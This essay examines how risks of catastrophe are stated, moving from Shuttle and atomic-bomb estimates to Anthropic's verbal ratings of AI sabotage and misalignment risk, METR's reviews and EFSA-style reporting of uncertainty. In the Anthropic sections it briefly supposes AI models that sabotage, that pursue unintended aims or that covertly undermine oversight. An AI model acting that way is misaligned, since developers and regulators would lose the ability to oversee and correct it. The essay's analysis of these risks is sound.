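After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA managers. As Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, noted, the managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. (The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA official who put the agency's estimate at 1 in 10,000.)

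Launch records suggested a much higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but doubted it could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials set these records aside because the rockets had no crews, and relied on "engineering judgment" instead.

NASA had a model for the part that failed, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some rings to a depth of one third of their radius. Tests suggested that a ring would hold until the damage was three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve.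 The people who approved the launch were not told how uncertain the formula was.

NASA analysts later used experience from thirty years of flights to recalculate the early risks. According to collectSPACE, a space history site, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, which included Challenger's last. These hindsight figures may be too high, because they imply only a 7 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, as they did. Still, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes.

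Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the real risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what even a detailed assessment at the time would have predicted. The engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold but had underestimated the danger. Benjamin and colleagues therefore want a margin between a calculated risk and the limit it has to meet, much as large projects keep a reserve in their budgets.

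Their factor of five is one of the few measurements of how much such assessments miss, but it would be a poor guide for the plants. If the real Shuttle risk was 1 in 10 per flight and an assessment would have given 1 in 50, the assessment would have missed a risk of 8 in 100. If a plant's assessment gave 1 in a million but missed a risk even a thousand times smaller than that, the plant's real risk would be 81 in a million.

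Assessments of new systems are especially likely to underestimate failure. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets fail more often than predicted because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many early faults. Benjamin and colleagues found that across nineteen launch systems, about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed, against 7 per cent over the long run. A certificate for newly installed plant software could have the same bias.

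### Three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe later told the science journalist John Horgan that he had calculated the reaction was "incredibly unlikely".

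Emil Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist later studied the problem in a Los Alamos report. According to Kent, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction to spread. They mentioned a "distant probability" that it could spread in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed, and recommended more work. They were warning that their model might be wrong, but they didn't estimate how likely that was. Bethe also gave no number when he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea was "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

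The famous figure of three in a million appeared in 1959, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck about an interview with Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the bomb test if the calculated chance of destroying the world had been higher than that, and that the result came out slightly lower. Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, since the Los Alamos report contains nothing to derive it from.

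Bethe gave two explanations for Compton's figure. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he says that Compton never saw the calculations, and an addendum quotes an earlier article in which Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, because he never corrected Buck's article. Either way, readers took the figure for the result of a calculation, and there seems to have been no calculation behind it.

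Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan's addendum gives the odds as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. In 2025 the Ukrainian news site dev.ua also wrote "1 in 3 million". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three of his students, calls the story "apocryphal" and gives three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure and 90 times Horgan's.

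That paper proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported Tegmark's call for AI companies to calculate it before they release such systems. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". His own estimate of the constant was 90 per cent.

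Allowing for model error lowers an estimate that high, whereas it raises the one in the plants' certificate. If there were an even chance that Tegmark's argument was flawed, and the risk were 10 per cent if it was, the total would fall from 90 to 50 per cent. Tegmark also wants several companies to agree on a standard way of calculating the constant, which would make their results easier to compare and increase the political pressure on the companies. But companies that all used one model of how humans might lose control would share its mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the model is right. Ord and colleagues recommend that different teams work from independent theories and models, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

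## How do AI developers and regulators state the chance of harm today?

Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate a Compton constant, but they mostly describe their risks in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated the danger from its own systems several times since October 2025, so readers can compare its wording over time.

### "Very low, but not fully negligible"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first of these ratings in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future duties under the company's safety policy. They assessed the risk of "sabotage", in which an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible" for Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began writing. They were moderately confident that the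 model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage undetected.

Bowman and colleagues were only describing the risk as they saw it. They avoided the term "safety case", the usual name for a documented argument that a system is safe enough, because it might imply that they had achieved a level of risk chosen in advance. With a harm certificate, somebody sets a limit first, and a calculation shows whether the system stays below it. Without a limit, a reader can't tell whether a risk described as "very low" is low enough.

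A reader also cannot tell how low "very low but not negligible" is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report before publication. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the phrase by quoting Anthropic's claim that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to catastrophe, so the reader has to guess what "significant" means. Definitions from other fields don't help, because "very low" is a range of probabilities on Calman's medical scale but a grade of evidence in an IPCC report.

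Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe in words, without probabilities. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that Anthropic's models would help people with few resources make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research, which could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, "very low". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Because the rating for automated research omits "but not negligible", a reader might infer that this risk was negligible, but Anthropic did not claim that.

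A footnote quantifies the size of the harm but not its chance. Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 per cent of its existing value. If that likelihood were 2 per cent, such sabotage would raise it to at least 3 per cent, and if it were 20 per cent, to at least 30 per cent. The minimum increase is ten times as large in the second case, but the rating of "very low but not negligible" could be the same in both.

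Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its systems add on top of the risk from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Ammann's relative bound differs from a total bound in much the same way. A company can add little risk even in a dangerous industry, so using one word for both kinds of risk can confuse readers.

### How the rating rose

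Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had risen but stayed in the same category, just as a probability can rise a thousandfold and remain "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section called it "very low". Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". Until then, readers could not tell which description was wrong. If the card had given two different numbers instead, readers could at least have checked them against a calculation.

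In August, the rating changed to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company had raised its estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
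| April 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low (corrected from "low") |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This differs a little from the headline about rising risks, though the headline is a natural reading of the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report's statement that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low".

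Raising the rating because uncertainty has grown makes sense if the rating works like an upper probability, which a single new pessimistic model can raise. It makes less sense if "low" is a best estimate, because more uncertainty doesn't necessarily change an average. Anthropic's wording fits both interpretations. In February, the company stated risk and uncertainty separately for new kinds of weapons, writing "low risk" and then adding "substantial uncertainty". A rating of "very low, but with more uncertainty than before" would have been more informative than "low".

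The definition of harm had also changed. In February, sabotage counted if it raised the risk of "catastrophic" outcomes, while the August definition refers to "significantly harmful" ones. The broader definition covers more events, so it can only raise the probability. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for the new rating, and the incidents may fully explain the change, but the two ratings cover different harms as well as different models.

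At least one close reader trusted Anthropic more after the rating got worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's 186-page report "a moderately positive update overall", provided that the company was not leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, but had not expected it to disclose them all.

### Multiplying words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August builds its verdict on misalignment out of eight claims, most of them about how likely or how harmful something is. Three kinds of misalignment have headings of their own:

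| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's wording | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | "Very unlikely" | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

To get an overall risk from these rows, a reader has to multiply the chance that each kind of misalignment exists by the harm it would do and the chance that safeguards fail, then add the results. The reader must first turn the words into numbers, and plausible choices give very different answers. In the middle row, if "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, safeguards have a 40 per cent chance of failing. If "very unlikely" means 10 per cent, the top of the IPCC's range, the chance of severe misalignment that nobody stops is 4 per cent, which few people would call low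 for a catastrophe. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000.

Anthropic bases the "very unlikely" in that row on four arguments and rates the likelihood separately for each. It judges this kind of misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on the results of its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training and on an examination of how it trained these particular models.

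Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 per cent, each for someone who started at even odds and knew only that argument. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply, and the combined probability is about 1 per cent. But if all four depend on one shared assumption, the combined probability might be no lower than 20 per cent.

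The clean record of earlier models and the good results in alignment tests share an assumption that models can't undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic judges models "unlikely" to have such strong covert abilities, but lists the possibility among its report's limitations. If models did have them, both kinds of evidence would be much less reassuring, just as a single cause can disable two safety systems in a reactor. Anyone who reads only "very unlikely" can't see this shared weakness.

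### How good was the evidence?

METR has reviewed several of these ratings and mostly agreed with them, but has criticised the reasons given for them. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

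A few weeks without an incident are limited evidence about rare events. A model that caused one catastrophe a year on average would still have a 92 per cent chance of getting through any given month without one. Those weeks are better evidence about smaller incidents, which should be more common if the model has dangerous tendencies.

METR's criticism of the "very low" rating for automated research was harsher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about what the model could do. In May, METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answers, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument for the rating did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research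 before fully automating it.

Even if all 16 employees had answered "no" and Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would still be consistent with up to 17 per cent of the staff disagreeing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The survey also measured opinions about ability, not the probability of a catastrophe.

METR agreed with the "very low" rating, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a whole field, also supported the rating. A regulator who sees only that both organisations chose "very low" can't tell that they had different reasons, or that METR thought the developer's evidence inadequate.

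Reviewers' access has also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their review as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

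Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. These judgments are compatible because the threshold concerns what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Anthropic was less confident than before. According to Axios, it explained that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

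A rating can also rest on a false assumption. In February, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests among the reasons why the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was very low. The Next Web reports that those filters were not running on some 133 million contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors may be much less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon. Still, if the chance of harm were 1 in a billion per chat, the chance of at least one harmful case over that many chats would be 12 per cent. The plants' certificate states its assumptions in the clause "given these three world models", but the short rating had no clause to warn readers that it depended on the filters.

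### Numbers for ability, words for risk

Developers use numbers mostly to describe what their models can do, rather than the chance of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry. It asks developers for a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a catastrophe. It gives no probability for "low" or "strong", and it acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

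Its threshold for automated research is much more exact. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. If an ordinary year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would match two ordinary years, or an 81-fold increase. Another way is for models to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An outsider with the right data could check whether a model had met either condition.

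The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also sorts models by capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because, as Axios put it, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In Lohn's proposed terms, this means that the Plausibility of such capabilities is not close to zero, but it leaves their Belief unspecified. OpenAI did not claim that Astra probably has these capabilities or that it almost certainly lacks them.

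Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way, with tests meant to warn the company before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews whether it has made the risk manageable, but it has not defined "manageable" as a probability.

SaferAI, a French group that works on risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. No company had stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, as the British nuclear regulator does for large accidents. The scores depend on which criteria the group chose and how it weighted them, but anyone can easily confirm that no company stated its risk tolerance this way by reading the frameworks.

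### What harm does the number describe?

SaferAI has tried to produce the missing numbers for cyber attacks by publishing nine models of attacks that criminals might carry out with the help of AI. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from experts and from language models prompted to act as experts. A computer then drew values at random from these estimates many thousands of times to produce a range of results. Readers can trace where such a number came from, which they can't do with a rating of "low", but the inputs are still judgements, and poor judgements will produce loss estimates that look precise.

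Published probabilities of larger catastrophes vary enormously, partly because they refer to different events. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* appeared in September 2026, less than a month after Anthropic rated its own risks as low. The two statements are compatible because the researcher was talking about AI in general, while Anthropic was rating the models it already had. The word "could" is also ambiguous, since the figure might be the chance that AI will kill everyone or the chance that it will become able to.

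In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked the same people to forecast both catastrophe and extinction, and their answers show how much the definition matters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Chance by 2100, caused by AI | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
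|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. A newspaper could correctly use this one study to report the "risk from AI" as either 12 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

Forecasts can also be conditional, as in the institute's 2025 study of biological risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent per year, or 1.5 per cent per year if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, these chances come to about 3 and 14 per cent. Someone who leaves out the condition and the time period could quote anything from 0.3 to 14 per cent for the same epidemic.

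### Should policy use such estimates?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable set of past cases for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and observation, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard their estimates as feelings expressed in numbers.

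They also doubt that anyone can show skill at this kind of forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to events whose true chance is 1 in 100,000. As with the self-driving car's failure-free miles, exposing the error with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 such forecasts with none of the events happening. A good record on elections, where the probabilities are nearer 50 per cent, doesn't show that someone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

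Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. One reply is the point from *Big Bang, Low Bar* that doing nothing is also a choice. If a safety rule costs a billion dollars, rejecting it implies that its expected benefit is worth less than a billion dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also still partly depends on a judgement about probability, because somebody has to decide how wide the range of estimates should be. If it runs from zero to 90 per cent, few costly measures will make sense at both ends.

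The criticism applies fully to the chance that all the models are wrong, but less to a harm certificate for the invented plants, because the certificate concerns a defined accident and engineers can test its underlying model against the plants' records.

### What the law requires

Regulators have so far allowed developers to state the chance of harm in words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from their most advanced models, which is more than most companies' own frameworks require. But the estimate can be a score such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages and losses in euros. The code also asks developers to set levels at which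 a risk becomes unacceptable, and it defines these levels mainly by what a model can do.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require developers to state the probability of these harms.

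Anthropic says its reports use "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence, and that it covers the Californian definition in separate documents. A Californian official would therefore be wrong to read "very low" in the February report as a statement about accidents with 50 deaths.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban would be hard to enforce against a rating in words. A prosecutor could compare "at most 1 in a million" with the company's own calculations, but would have to establish what "very low" meant before proving it false.

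New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's model but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. These state rules may not last because, according to thezvi, Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override much of state AI law.

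## How should an AI harm certificate be reported?

Neither the European code nor the American state laws specify how a developer should report a probability of harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, has dealt with a similar problem for years, because its scientists estimate risks from incomplete evidence and officials and consumers act on the results. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains how EFSA's scientists should work out their uncertainty, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) advises on how to word it.

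Both documents distinguish how often a harm occurs from how certain experts are about that frequency. In one of Hart and colleagues' examples, a panel is 90 per cent certain that a virus will affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. For the invented plants, the engineers could similarly state that they are 99.9 per cent certain that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in a million per plant per year.

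EFSA adapted its probability scale from the IPCC's. It has nine terms, from "almost impossible" (0–1 per cent) to "almost certain" (99–100 per cent). According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, EFSA revised the scale after trying it in real assessments, and its bands no longer overlap. EFSA's "very unlikely" means 5 to 10 per cent, while the IPCC's starts at zero. Benford and colleagues tell scientists not to use the scale for how often a harm occurs, but allow it for the probability that the harm occurs more often than a stated level. A developer could therefore use the scale for the probability that the bound holds, but not for the chance of the accident itself.

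When scientists describe a probability in words, they put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)". EFSA's 2024 opinion *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones* follows this order. A model estimated the infectivity of gelatine made from the bones of one infected animal, and a working group then judged the uncertainties the model left out. A harm certificate needs the same two steps.

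### A one-page report for the regulator

EFSA writes for three audiences, which it calls entry, informed and technical. The full calculation behind a certificate would suit technical readers. The page below is for a regulator deciding on the licence. It uses the figures for the invented plants from earlier sections and adds some invented details about the evidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | An accident that kills ten or more people at a plant while the software is in charge. The figures give the total chance, not the increase over older software. They leave out smaller accidents, injuries and pollution. |
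| System and limits | Version 1 of the control software, at no more than 5,000 plants of the types listed in the licence, for ten years. |
| One plant, one year | Lowest value: 2 in a billion (mildest model). Highest value: 1,000 in a billion, which is 1 in a million (most pessimistic model). The plants' records do not show which model is right. Neither value is a central estimate. |
| All 5,000 plants, ten years | Chance of at least one accident: at most 1 in 10,000 (mildest model) or at most 500 in 10,000 (most pessimistic model). |
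| One resident | These figures do not give any person's own risk, which depends on the site. |
| Comparison | Plants with human operators have an accident rate of 500 in a billion per plant per year. This lies between the lowest and highest values, so the figures do not show whether the software is safer. |
| Main assumption | At least one of the three models is accurate enough. The engineers judge this to be 99% to 99.99% certain. If it is wrong, they think the chance of an accident could be 1 in 100 per plant per year, or about one accident a week across all plants. Allowing for this raises the highest value for one plant from 1 in a million to between 2 and 100 in a million. |
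| Evidence | Grade C: only the developer has checked the models. The figures leave out deliberate attacks on the software, because the engineers could not estimate how likely these are. |
| End of validity | The certificate ends if the software changes, a plant adds a process that is not on the list, any plant has an accident of this kind, or a plant's readings fall outside what all three models predicted. Human operators then run the affected plants until the regulator accepts a new certificate. After an accident, that means every plant. |

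### What each field guards against

Hart and colleagues ask communicators to say exactly which event, population, place and period a number refers to, and to state any conditions. The first four rows follow that advice, but the evidence for them varies.

The "harm" row should stop readers from applying the figure to every accident. No experiment seems to have tested whether a list of exclusions does this, so the case for one rests on common sense and on the wide gaps between forecasts of differently defined catastrophes. There is better evidence for giving the total chance. A treatment that cuts a risk from 8 to 4 per cent sounds far more impressive when described as a 50 per cent reduction than as a fall of four percentage points. Hart and colleagues cite experiments in which the relative figure swayed people even when they also saw the absolute one, and they advise against giving both.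 The row also describes the harm in plain terms and leaves its likelihood to numbers, since readers may interpret a word like "unlikely" differently when the outcome is worse.

The certificate specifies the system it covers because a reader might otherwise apply the figure to a new version of the software. The evidence for this again comes from cases, such as Anthropic's rating that relied on filters that weren't always running.

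The evidence for specifying the unit is strong. Trevena and colleagues describe a doctor who tells patients that an antidepressant carries a 30 to 50 per cent chance of sexual problems. The doctor means 30 to 50 per cent of patients, but some patients think it means 30 per cent of their own sexual encounters. The seat-belt experiment and the misquoted British nuclear limit also show that the unit matters. The page therefore gives both the plant-year figure and the total for the whole fleet, which is 50,000 times as large, and states that neither is a resident's own risk.

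Another advantage of the fleet figures is that they run from 1 to 500 in 10,000, within the range of risks that Freeman and colleagues tested, while the figures for one plant lie far below it. Both fleet values are upper limits for their model, whether or not the accidents share a cause.

Experiments show that some people misread ranges, either by treating all values as equally likely or by choosing the end they prefer. In one set of studies that Hart and colleagues review, between 8 and 12 per cent of people thought the ends of a range were more likely than the middle. In another, 22 per cent focused on the highest value. It is less clear that labels help. Giving a best estimate and a confidence level made these mistakes less common, but a credal set has no best estimate. The labels "mildest model" and "most pessimistic model" at least show where each end came from. Both ends have the same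 denominator, a billion, so that readers can compare them.

EFSA discourages ranges without a probability because it considers their meaning undefined. On that view, "between 2 and 1,000 in a billion" is incomplete until the engineers state how certain they are that the true chance lies inside it. They do this in the "main assumption" row. The row also follows Hart and colleagues' advice to give a second value with a one-sided bound, so that readers don't fix on the only number they see. Here the second value is the 1 in 100 that might apply if all the models are wrong.

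EFSA's top band, 99 to 100 per cent, would be too wide for this row. At 99.99 per cent certainty, model error adds 1 in a million to the highest value for one plant, and at 99 per cent it adds 100 in a million. Benford and colleagues allow experts to choose their own ranges, and the engineers need a narrower one. The evidence that people overlook this kind of error comes from historical cases, including the Space Shuttle estimates, not from experiments on readers.

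The evidence grade has its own row so that readers don't mistake it for a probability, as even climate scientists have done with the IPCC's confidence terms. Hart and colleagues avoid the word "confidence" partly because it has a technical meaning in statistics. A letter is also harder to confuse with a percentage. In this invented scheme, C means that only the developer has checked the models, B means that outsiders have repeated the calculation, and A means that they have also tested the models' predictions against new data. Anyone can verify such a grade, but nobody has tested whether readers understand it.

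When engineers can't estimate something, Benford and colleagues require them to name the gap and explain why they couldn't measure it. The engineers may not call it "minor" or "unlikely", because anyone who could say that could also give a rough number. The entry on deliberate attacks follows this rule.

The last row is meant to keep readers from treating a certificate as permanent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar rule in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). In their example, a fictional company ties its safety claim to one version of an AI coding agent and one set of permissions. If either changes, the agent may suggest code but not add it to the product until the agent passes the tests again. For the plants, readings that none of the models predicted are a useful trigger for reassessment because they can reveal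 a bad model before anyone dies.

### Three sentences for the public

A resident needs much less than the regulator:

> The company calculates that, with the new software, the chance that an accident at your local chemical plant kills ten or more people is at most 1 in a million each year. Across all 5,000 plants that will use the software, the chance of at least one such accident in ten years is at most 5% (500 in 10,000) and could be as low as 0.01% (1 in 10,000). These figures could be much too low if the company's models of the plants are wrong, so human operators will take over again if the software changes or any plant has an accident of this kind.

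The second sentence gives a percentage and a number out of 10,000, as Freeman and colleagues recommend. It also gives both ends of the range, as EFSA advises, but only for the whole fleet. A developer's supporters can still quote the low end, though "1 in 10,000" is less flattering than "2 in a billion".

In EFSA's advice for entry-level readers, Hart and colleagues want communicators to state the more likely outcome, so that a 5 per cent probability becomes 95 per cent certainty that the event won't happen. This rule is for the experts' certainty about a conclusion. For the rate of a harm, Hart and colleagues recommend frequencies. The rule shouldn't be applied to the accident itself, because it would produce "99.9999 per cent certain that no accident will happen", which is nearly the same as the "99.9999 per cent safe" that a regulator should refuse.

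The third sentence mentions what will happen as well as what might be wrong. In research by Frewer and colleagues, people accepted uncertainty more readily when it came from the scientific process than from government inaction. Hart and colleagues reasonably infer that news of uncertainty may alarm people less if they also hear what the authorities are doing, though the study didn't test this directly.

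### Comparisons with other risks

People seem to need comparisons to make sense of a tiny probability, but the wrong comparison can make them angry. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. They ranked highest those that compare a risk with the same risk at another time, with an official standard, or with another estimate of the same risk. Comparisons with unrelated risks, such as smoking or driving, ranked lowest. If a manager tells neighbours that the plant is safer than their cars, they may conclude that the manager is dismissing their concerns, because they chose to drive but didn't choose to live with the plant's risk.

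The ranking was the authors' judgement. In 1990, Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it by asking four groups of people to rate 14 of the manual's example statements. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking, so a developer can't rely on the ranking to choose a comparison without testing it. The result doesn't show that comparisons with driving are harmless, because rating a sentence on paper is different from hearing it from a plant manager after a leak.

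Freeman and colleagues' findings are closer to the manual's advice. They found that the chances of unrelated events did little to give people a sense of scale for their risk from COVID-19. They recommend "personas" instead, short descriptions of people at different levels of the same risk, with their ages and illnesses. Someone can see whether their own risk is more like that of a healthy 30-year-old or a sick 80-year-old. For the plants, the equivalent would be a few real types of site, such as a small water works and a large refinery, each with its chance of the same accident. This would also supply the context that restored people's sensitivity to probability in the chemical-plant insurance experiments.

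Readers choosing between two options need to see them compared. In April 2021, British regulators were deciding who should receive the AstraZeneca vaccine, which caused a rare kind of blood clot. Freeman's group at Cambridge, the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, drew them a chart. For each age group, it compared the number of clots expected per 100,000 vaccinated people with the number of intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. Separate versions showed low, medium and high levels of infection. When infection was low, the expected number of clots among people in their twenties was slightly higher than the number of admissions prevented. Among older people, the benefit was many times the harm. That month, the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 be offered a different vaccine where possible.

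The chart worked with tiny risks because both bars had the same denominator, so a reader only had to see which was longer. But it simplified the choice by comparing a clot with an intensive-care admission, which are different harms, and by leaving out the benefit to other people from slower spread of the virus. Its use in an official briefing isn't evidence that viewers understood it.

A regulator deciding on the plants could use the same layout to compare human operators with the software. The human rate would fall inside the software's range, so the chart would correctly show that neither option is clearly safer.

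### Testing drafts on readers

The guidance behind this form has large gaps. Hart and colleagues reviewed 57 papers, and only four reported experiments on the kind of people who use EFSA's advice, such as officials and interest groups. Most used students or people recruited in shopping centres and online. Only one explicitly asked participants what the message said, while the others mostly asked for their own reactions to it.

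Those two questions need separate answers. A resident who understands that the chance is at most 1 in a million may still be frightened, and one who isn't worried at all may have misread "million" as "billion". A test of the certificate should therefore begin with questions that have right answers:

- Does the figure of 5 per cent describe your local plant or all 5,000?
- Does the company know where in the range the true chance lies?
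- What happens to the certificate if the software changes?

Questions about worry and trust can follow.

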